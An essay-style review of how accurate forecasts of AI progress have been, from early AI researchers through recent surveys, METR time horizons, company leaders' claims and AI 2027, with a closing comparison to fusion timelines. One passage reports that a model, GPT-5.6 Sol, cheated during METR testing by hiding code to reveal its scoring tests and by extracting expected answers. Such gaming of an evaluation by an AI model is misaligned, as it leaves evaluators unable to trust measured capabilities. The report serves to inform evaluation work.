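AI Impacts removed duplicates, surveys and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. Six dated from before 1980, and all six gave a shorter time until AI than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 percent, of the time. So the field's founders were probably unusually optimistic, at least in public. But predictions made before 2000 gave about the same time until AI as those made after.

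The collection probably makes forecasters as a whole look more optimistic than they were. MIRI notes that people who think AI is imminent are more likely to say so publicly. AI Impacts found that public statements gave dates about ten years earlier than surveys of similar people, though the comparison is rough. Muehlhauser adds that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI researchers, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

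He also found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The popular story that AI researchers have promised human-level machines every decade since the 1950s is therefore wrong about two of those decades. Most researchers seem to have learned from the early failures and stopped giving dates.

### Forecasting without a trend

Armstrong and Sotala give a good reason to expect bad forecasts even from honest experts. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, but someone predicting the first human-level AI can do neither. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that takes mostly work and money from progress that needs a new idea, whose timing is much harder to predict. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that was solved in November 2026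 with the help of AI.

Most of the forecasters had no measurements to extrapolate from. Simon and Newell had a few working programs, and Good reasoned from the brains of lizards and babies. The three predictions from 1971 to 1992 extrapolated the growth of computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. That trend was real, but it covered only hardware, so to predict when human-level AI would arrive, the forecasters had to assume that someone would know how to program the machine by then.

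This record is a good reason to distrust both dates based on intuition and confident claims that a task is beyond computers. It is much weaker evidence against forecasts that extrapolate from measurements of what AI systems can do, because hardly any of these forecasters had such measurements.

Muehlhauser tried to imagine what he would have believed at the time. With less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might have shared the excitement. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce, though he says he can't be sure because he already knew what happened.

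## Have recent forecasts of AI been too fast or too slow?

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd, who in October 2026 scored several groups' recent forecasts. An OpenAI system solved one in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

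Most forecasters in recent years have underestimated how well AI would do on tests, though company leaders have more often predicted too much by the dates they gave. Forecasts that AI would have little effect on jobs and output have held so far. Simon and Minsky had a few working programs to reason from, while recent forecasters have had benchmark scores and revenue figures, and many have given numbers that anyone can check.

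### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) compares the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants, with the earlier ones. Some participants estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated this for every *occupation*. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance.

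| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates in the two columns should be close, but they are about 70 years apart. The question format also affected the forecasts. In 2023, participants who gave the year when they thought the chance would reach 50 percent expected machines to do every task in 17 years, while the answers of those who gave the chance for a set of years implied 34. The year 2047 is a compromise between these two results and should not be given much weight.

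The changes between surveys are more informative. From 2016 to 2022, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved by only one year, and researchers in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of 18 milestones than those in 2016 had. Then ChatGPT came out, and within about a year the date for AI doing every task moved 13 years earlier. Dates for the 32 specific tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers apparently changed their minds much more about when AI would be able to do everything than about when it would be able to do particular tasks.

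The Millennium Prize problem that AI solved concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The 2054 forecast would be hard to defend even if Buckmaster deserved much of the credit for Navier–Stokes.

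The researchers' median of 2054 allows for some chance of a solution in 2026. If the chance were the same every year, a 50 percent chance within 30 years would imply about a 4 percent chance within 21 months. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible score. Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, did only slightly better with a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

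The mathematics forecast was the furthest off, but a software forecast was probably a little slow as well. In 2023, the researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. By late 2026, AI often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is too early to score the dates in the table.

### What the LEAP panel expected

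The best recent comparison of forecasts by the public, experts and superforecasters comes from LEAP, a panel whose members answer the same questions at the same time. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared some of its forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
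| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average in all three groups | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Most members: about 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
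| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most members: 4% | 5.7% |

Every outcome in the table beat the usual forecast. According to Todd, the superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and the experts underestimated it less. The superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament. They seem to have learned from that, because by spring 2026 they expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did.

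Todd has a stake in the conclusion. The sample includes Todd's own forecasts, and Todd chose which ones to compare. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and an article concluding that everyone underestimated AI suits that argument. But the article also includes a good deal of evidence against its conclusion. Todd counts five formal forecasts. The outcome fell within the stated range for three of them, and the other two were much too slow.

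The article's date creates a bias unrelated to Todd, because anyone who scores forecasts early will find mostly the ones that were too slow. In October 2026, AI could already have passed the number forecast for the end of the year, proving the forecast too low, but nobody could yet say that a forecast was too high. Todd's median forecast for revenue at the end of 2026, for example, was $225 billion, which may turn out to be far too much but still had two months to come true. The bias can't explain FrontierMath, though, because the forecast of 32 percent was already wrong by October and will still be wrong in January.

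Todd blames most of the slow forecasts on uncertainty about which trend to extend. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old pace and the new one. This was sensible given what people knew, but the faster pace continued and those numbers were too low.

### Forecasters who came close

Some forecasters did not underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited readers to predict AI's progress that year. Epoch AI analyzed the answers of the 421 participants.

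| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

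The median forecast was almost exactly right twice, too high once and too low twice. The LEAP forecasts look worse in comparison. These forecasters expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while months later most LEAP members expected less than 32 percent by the end of 2026.

The participants were an unusual group. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years before the researchers' date of 2047.

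Survey participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but their predictions were no more accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. The survey therefore doesn't support the conclusion that people who expect human-level AI soon understand AI best. According to Epoch AI, someone may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that human-level AI is decades away, because the benchmarks leave out most of what makes work hard.

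The same people did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They predicted that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

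The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as guessing 50 percent every time. The forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

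### How METR measures a time horizon

Of all the measures of AI progress, forecasters now argue most about METR's time horizon. METR finds out how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software. It runs an AI system on the same tasks and estimates how the system's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon, as *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, is the human time at which that chance equals a chosen rate, such as 50 percent. A simple curve of the kind METR uses is

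*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon at 50 percent, and *k* controls how quickly success falls off. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted when they came out. They imply that *k* is about 0.8. GPT-5's chance on a task twice as long as its horizon would then be about 36 percent, so it doesn't suddenly fail beyond the horizon.

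Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026) that 50 percent time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR could check, compared with about one hour in March 2025. That growth over 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than METR's estimate, but the comparison is loose because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

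METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without assuming that METR knows exactly how long each task takes a person. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but all the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR happened to time unusually fast or unusually slow people. The doubling time could be wrong too if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which the reanalysis couldn't test.

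Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another flaw. For AI systems, tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looked, but it doesn't help explain the growth in 2026, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

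Cheating is a newer problem in measuring AI progress. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it, and in another task it extracted the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in its standard setup, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated those attempts.

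### Has AI passed the eight-hour mark?

LEAP's median forecasts for eight-hour software tasks at 80 percent success ranged from 2028 among the superforecasters to 2037 among the public.

METR's 27-hour figure is for 50 percent success, so it doesn't settle whether AI can already do such tasks. GPT-5's horizon at 50 percent was 5.5 times its horizon at 80 percent, and the ratio for OpenAI's earlier model o3 was 4.6. If similar ratios still hold, 27 hours at 50 percent corresponds to five or six hours at 80 percent. Another rough method gives a higher estimate. METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at about 3.1 hours in May, and doubling that every 3.6 months gives between ten and eleven hours by late November. But Todd wrote in late October that a forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track, which suggests that no measured model was far past six hours at that point.

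AI has probably just passed the mark or will pass it within months. If growth continues at anything like its present rate, even the superforecasters' date will be too late, and the public's will be wrong by about ten years.

People who extended the recent trend have done better. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours at 50 percent success by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March METR had estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the forecast was much too conservative. That judgment now looks hasty. The 12-hour estimate had an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long, and METR's November estimate was 27 hours. The November estimate used new tasks, so an exact comparison is impossible, but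 the original forecast seems to have been good.

Progress has also been slower than some people expected. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and models reached eight hours about six months later.

### Work that is harder to check

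METR's longest time horizons are for tasks with answers it can check. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR had them design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

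The likely reason is again that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and no program can tell whether a new research direction was a good choice. METR reports that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has yet measured well how fast they are improving.

Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks in other ways. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that led its overall ranking, real tasks from its office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

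The most serious challenge to forecasts from time horizons is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). It compares figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside their own companies with an extrapolation that converts a model's overall benchmark results into a time horizon. On September 1 the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The 26.7 hours is unrelated to METR's 27, which was measured at a different success rate. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the gaps were smaller but still very large, at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

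Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. A person may ask for a result that the data can't give, or leave out something the AI needs to know. If 15 percent of tasks are like this, the AI has to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to succeed on 80 percent overall. With GPT-5's curve, that alone would make its horizon 5.5 times shorter, but this would explain only part of a 33-fold gap. Naam is probably right that a benchmark horizon greatly overstates the length of work that people can hand over without supervision.

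Naam also argues that the companies' internal horizons grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated ones. If that continues, forecasts of automated research will be too early even though METR's measurements are correct. Five months of data from two companies is limited evidence, though, and Anthropic has published nothing as detailed.

### Company leaders and their six months

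Todd found that company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months. The claims below are among the best known.

| Date | Who | Claim | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Not by 2020, nor by 2024 |
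| 2024 | Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Arguably a few months late |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months | Missed; unclear since |
| By April 2025 | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | AGI within five years | Due by 2030 |
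| July 2025 | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | AI will make major advances in mathematics | Came true in 2026 |

Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code is the natural test of the rule, because it looked about six months ahead. The rule extends that to eighteen months, or September 2026. By then AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, but "most" may be less than 90 percent, and those companies write a tiny share of the world's software. The rule holds if Amodei meant companies like Anthropic and probably fails if he meant everyone who writes software.

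Altman's forecast fits the rule better. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) notes that AI agents that write software became popular in early 2026, when annualized revenue from Anthropic's Claude Code passed $2.5 billion. But Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce, so his forecast was hard to get wrong.

For longer forecasts, the rule presumably means that things take one to three times as long as promised. Musk's robotaxis were due within about 20 months, so by this rule they should have arrived by the spring of 2024, and they didn't. By the same calculation, the AI smarter than any human that Musk predicted should arrive by 2029. Because the rule allows three times the promised wait, it can't be proven wrong for years, and few people will still be checking by then.

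The rule therefore works tolerably for software products in 2025 and 2026, the period Todd took it from, but not for cars. It also doesn't cover Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, which the sceptic Gary Marcus had dismissed as "pure fantasy".

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judges similar claims much more harshly than Todd does. It counts one hit among five settled forecasts, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and marks the claims above about code, agents and superhuman intelligence as missed. The two differ mostly on what counts as being wrong. The Ledger marks a forecast that comes true three months late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it slightly optimistic. How late the forecasts were matters more for deciding whether to believe the leaders at all, but the Ledger's standard is the better one for someone signing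 a contract with a delivery date.

The Ledger also collects the most prominent predictions, which are seldom the most careful. For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review that makes about ten predictions for the next year, graded 69 of its own from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

### How accurate was *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Scott Alexander, who was about to win the bet on image generators, was one of the writers. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for superintelligence, but each writer's median estimate was somewhat later. Many readers took 2027 as their prediction.

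By the summer of 2025, the scenario looked too fast. It had the best score on SWE-bench Verified reaching 85 percent by the end of August, but the actual best was about 75 percent then and only 80.9 percent in December. A commenter on tdo's post thought GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80 percent success was strong evidence against the scenario's steepest curve, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter couldn't see how any model that year would have eight times GPT-5's horizon, and none did. But by May 2026, METR had measured a model with more than seven times GPT-5's horizon.

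*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, something the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take about 18. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent, and Todd puts it at 70 to 90 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario, and the February estimate would also have been 75 percent if they had averaged over single predictions instead of groups of similar ones. But an outsider who expected 2025 and 2026 to be much like the years before would have done far worse. The scenario was too slow on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

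The writers have moved their own dates both later and earlier. Between the start of 2026 and April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because horizons were growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo also lowered an estimate of the horizon such an AI would need, from three years of human work at 80 percent success to one year, after seeing what a new model could do.

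One working year is about 2,000 hours, or 250 times eight hours. Getting there from eight hours takes about eight doublings, or 29 months at METR's rate. If AI's time horizon is eight hours now, the trend reaches one year in the spring of 2029, later than Kokotajlo's median. A date in 2028 therefore requires the trend to speed up. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that people strongly disagree about whether it will. They also admit that AI might not be able to replace the programmers at any time horizon, however long.

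In November the forecasts shifted again, toward earlier dates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was quite possible, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that, if this is right, the speed-up is running five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect an AI that could replace Anthropic's human researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 percent chance of that before 2029.

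This is a large change to base on one estimate. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it could be interpreted in several ways. Readers can't check the number that the new date depends on, though they will find out fairly soon whether the date was right.

### Tests, products and the economy

On benchmarks, most recent forecasts were too slow, and the largest errors were in mathematics. The forecasters who came close, such as Cotra and the AI Digest's readers, mostly expected the fast growth since 2024 to continue. They were right over only about two years, and expecting that pace to last until 2030 is a much bolder claim than theirs.

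Even forecasters who expected rapid progress underestimated how much people would pay for AI products. But particular products usually came later than company leaders had said, and AI still does long pieces of ordinary work less well than you would expect from its test scores. Revenue can grow quickly anyway, because a programmer may gladly pay for an assistant whose work needs checking every ten minutes.

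For the economy as a whole, the cautious forecasts have been right. Most forecasters didn't expect AI to have a large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. This is compatible with the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July, which is about a third of one percent of American GDP and comes partly from abroad. LEAP's figure for the share of work tasks done with AI's help, 5.7 percent, was higher than expected but still small, and that help doesn't necessarily make the tasks much faster.

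The best-known failed forecast about AI is Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2016 Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists.

Hinton's forecast covered both a task and an occupation. Software did become very good at finding many abnormalities in scans. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, compare them with the patient's history, talk to other doctors and answer for mistakes. Cheaper scan reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys may have been thinking of similar differences between tasks and occupations when they put the automation of every occupation 70 years after the automation of every task,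 though the surveys defined automation without regard to whether anyone would use the machines.

None of this is strong evidence about the 2030s. Large economic effects would normally come after the capability and the products, so both an optimist and a sceptic would have predicted none in 2026. The forecasts on which they disagree, such as AGI within five years, can't be checked yet.

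## Does fusion's record give reason to doubt AI timelines?

Nobody can yet check forecasts of AGI by 2030, so people who doubt them often argue by analogy with fusion. In *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, Chambers (2026) expects AGI to stay as far off as fusion always has. Fusion's record gives some support to a more careful version of this argument.

### Why promises deserve a discount

The people who know a new technology best usually make their living from it. For decades, fusion scientists told governments that they could transform the world's energy supply, gave dates and asked for money. Many were sincere, and they knew far more about plasma than the officials did, but no fusion power station was built. The heads of AI companies now promise an even larger transformation within a few years, and they raise much more money. Someone who remembers fusion can reasonably give such promises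 little weight.

Private money may make the problem worse. The physicist Steven Cowley complained in ASME's *Fusion Time* that fusion companies make claims to investors without the scrutiny that scientists around the world give to public projects. AI companies' claims to investors about unreleased models largely escape such scrutiny too.

AI researchers have their own record of overoptimistic forecasts. Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, recalls that many speech researchers in the 1990s thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away, and kept saying so for decades. From 1997 on, Bill Gates predicted at different times that speech recognition would become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Pieraccini admits, with some embarrassment, that he made such promises too.

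How much to discount a promoter's promise depends on how often promoters would make the same promise if the technology were far away. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance of AGI within ten years. If company leaders would promise it 90 percent of the time when it really is that close, and 80 percent of the time when it isn't, then hearing the promise should raise your estimate only to 22 percent. If they would always promise it, your estimate should stay at 20 percent. Fusion's record therefore gives good reason to ignore promises from people with a stake in AI and look for other evidence, but little reason to conclude that AGI is far away.

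*AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a bolder argument. Physicists know the laws that govern fusion and understand in detail what a reactor needs, yet the post still puts fusion at least 15 years away. Nobody has a comparable theory of general intelligence, so the post argues that AGI will take at least as long. A commenter replied that the better-understood technology doesn't necessarily come first. Hitler planned a European railway with tracks three metres apart, which required no new science, and nobody built it. Engineers also made chatbots and image generators work without a theory of them as good as plasma physics.

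### Products and trends

The usual reply is that AI, unlike fusion, is useful at every stage of its development. A fusion experiment that reaches half the gain it needs has no electricity to sell, while a chatbot that is right most of the time already has customers. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in money at a rate of $100 billion a year, or about as much every seven weeks as the whole fusion industry has raised since 2021. Customers can judge the product for themselves, so they rely much less on promises. Outsiders also measure trends in AI's progress, and forecasters who extended those trends have recently done well.

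This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AI progress is imaginary, but a weaker defence of particular dates. Fusion also had a measured trend, and the triple product stopped growing just when an extrapolation would have predicted a reactor within a few years. According to Pieraccini, companies launched speech recognition products in the 1990s, but meeting the expectations of the time took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. Someone watching the early products improve could not have foreseen that technology. Useful products are good evidence that a field will keep its funding, but not of how much work remains.

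### N years on, N years away

If promises carry little information, a sceptic could try to forecast only from how long the research has already taken. Turchi, who has worked with plasma physics for sixty years, noticed that forecasts in fusion briefings seemed to follow this method. A decade into the research, people expected a reactor in another decade. After two decades they expected to need two more, and after three decades, three more.

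A forecaster who knew only how long people had been trying would give exactly these figures. Let *T* be the total time from the start of the research to success, and *t* the time that has passed so far. With no other information, we have no reason to think we are near the beginning of the wait or near its end, so the fraction *f* = *t*/*T* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is *T* − *t*, which equals *t*/*f* − *t*. It is longer than *x* years if

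*t*/*f* − *t* > *x*, which means that *f* < *t* / (*t* + *x*)

Since *f* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it is below a given number is that number. Therefore

P(wait > *x*) = *t* / (*t* + *x*)

The chance is one half when *x* = *t*, so the median wait after *t* years of trying is another *t* years.

The same formula follows from a more realistic picture, in which success has a constant but unknown chance of arriving at any moment. If every rate λ seems equally likely at the start, then *t* years of failure make high rates improbable, and averaging over the rates that remain gives

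∫ *t* e^(−λ*t*) e^(−λ*x*) dλ = *t* / (*t* + *x*)

where λ runs from zero to infinity.

The American fusion programme began in 1951, 75 years ago. AI is about 70 years old, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference where the field took shape.

| Chance of success within | Fusion, after 75 years | AI, after 70 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| 10 years | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| 20 years | 21.1% | 22.2% |
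| 50 years | 40.0% | 41.7% |

The two columns are almost the same, although millions of people use AI every day and no fusion plant has ever supplied a grid. The rule leaves out nearly everything we know about both technologies. Its ranges are also extremely wide. For AI, it gives a 90 percent chance that the remaining wait is between about 4 and 1,330 years.

It isn't even clear when to start counting. According to the LessWrong post, people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the 1830s. Counting from then makes the median wait about 190 years. If the relevant research began in 2012, when neural networks started to take over the field, the median wait is 14 years.

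The rule also can't account for new methods. It gives a mathematical problem that has been open for a hundred years a 1 percent chance of being solved within the next year, even if someone has just built a much better tool for solving it. In 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, which would be weak evidence against the rule on its own, but it also solved hundreds of other open problems that year. Each had a long record of failure, and those records contained no information about the tool that would solve them.

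The rule is still quite sensible as a starting point for someone who knows nothing else. It also gives fusion researchers a partial defence, since an honest forecaster who applied it every year would have predicted 10 more years, then 20, then 30. A receding date therefore doesn't prove hype by itself. But the people who gave those briefings claimed to know much more than how long they had been trying.

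### Which way the dates have moved

Under Turchi's rule, the wait for fusion grows by one year every year, so the promised date moves two years later every year. Published forecasts have slipped more slowly than that. Gizmodo found one recollection from the 1960s that put fusion 50 years away and a 1986 conference panel that put it 25 to 30 years away, and both point to roughly the 2010s. In the publications that Takeda and colleagues collected, the promised dates moved later by less than a year per year. Turchi was summarizing a lifetime of briefings from memory, and people probably remember the most pessimistic version of a pattern most easily.

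AI researchers' forecasts have moved in the opposite direction from fusion forecasts. In the AI Impacts surveys, the combined forecast put machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023. The expected wait shrank by three years per calendar year, when it would have shrunk by only one if the researchers had kept predicting the same date. For fusion, the trend lines show the wait shrinking by less than half a year per calendar year.

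This is decent evidence that AI isn't simply repeating fusion's pattern, but it doesn't show that the new dates are right. Excitement over ChatGPT could have caused some of the shift. A forecast that moves 13 years in about a year wasn't very well founded to begin with, and the new one may not be either.

### Trials, errors and money

The same joke, with the same thirty years, used to circulate about electric rocket engines, according to Turchi. Hundreds of spacecraft now use them. Turchi credits frequent tests with a short turnaround, which let engineers learn at a pace that had nothing to do with how old the field was. Useful fusion tests may be too big and expensive for that. (Turchi works for a company called Compact Fusion Systems and places some hope in smaller machines.)

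This suggests comparing fusion and AI by how fast their developers can learn.

| | Fusion | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One trial | Hours for a laser shot, decades and billions of dollars for a large new machine | Hours or days for a small experiment, months and a great deal of hardware for a leading model |
| Partial success | Teaches physicists something, but produces no electricity to sell | Often good enough to sell |
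| Time until errors show | Years for damage to materials; some appear only in the next machine | Minutes for code that doesn't run; years for bad medical or business advice |
| Funding | Fell for decades in the United States; now growing, mostly from private investors | Growing quickly, partly from sales |
| Construction | A new, unusual machine for most big steps | Data centres and chips, which serve many experiments |

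The National Ignition Facility is lucky to fire two shots a day, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, and at that rate a thousand shots take about 16 months. OpenAI's image model can draw a thousand low-quality pictures, one after another, in less than two hours. This comparison overstates AI's advantage, because drawing a picture only tests a finished model, and training a better one takes far longer. But it gives an idea of how much more often AI developers can find out that they were wrong.

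AI research isn't cheap, however. Another commenter on the LessWrong post argued that ITER's cost should be compared with everything AI researchers spend on chips during the decades it takes to build the reactor, not with the cost of training one model. Data centres also need land, power and time, so construction could still slow AI down. Unlike ITER, though, a data centre is useful from the day it opens, whether or not AGI is achieved.

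On all five features, AI looks more like the technologies that improved quickly. The comparison explains the past well, but it doesn't show whether fast trials can solve AI's remaining problems. Speech researchers could also test their programs cheaply, yet their forecasts were wrong for decades.

### Which technologies get cheaper with experience?

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published experience rates for energy technologies. These are the percentage cost reductions per doubling of cumulative production that Wright's law describes. They looked at 12 technologies, according to IIT Delhi, where Malhotra works, and explained the differences in rates by how complex each technology's design is and how much people have to customize it for each site.

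Complexity here means more than the number of parts. In an interview for Roberts's *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt proposed a simple test: if you change one component, do you have to change many others, and do you know how? You can put a bigger battery of the same voltage into a phone without changing anything else, but a wind turbine fitted with longer blades may eventually fall apart.

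A solar module is simple by this test, and it looks the same in India as in Switzerland. But making one takes hundreds of steps, and manufacturers can try to improve each step while the factory is running. They learned, for example, to cut the silicon into thinner slices and waste less of it. A nuclear plant has many parts that affect each other in ways engineers discover only after building it. They can apply what they learn only to the next plant, which may be built many years later and in another country. By this reasoning, fusion should get cheaper slowly. *Nuclear energy*, a more recent article by Tang, Noll and colleagues, including Schmidt, concludes that the leading magnetic and laser designs are unlikely to become competitive, and advises governments not to rely on them as a core part of a clean energy system.

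That forecast relies on analogy, since there is no fusion plant and so no initial price to work from. It also covers costs after the first plant, so we can't use it to predict when the first plant will work.

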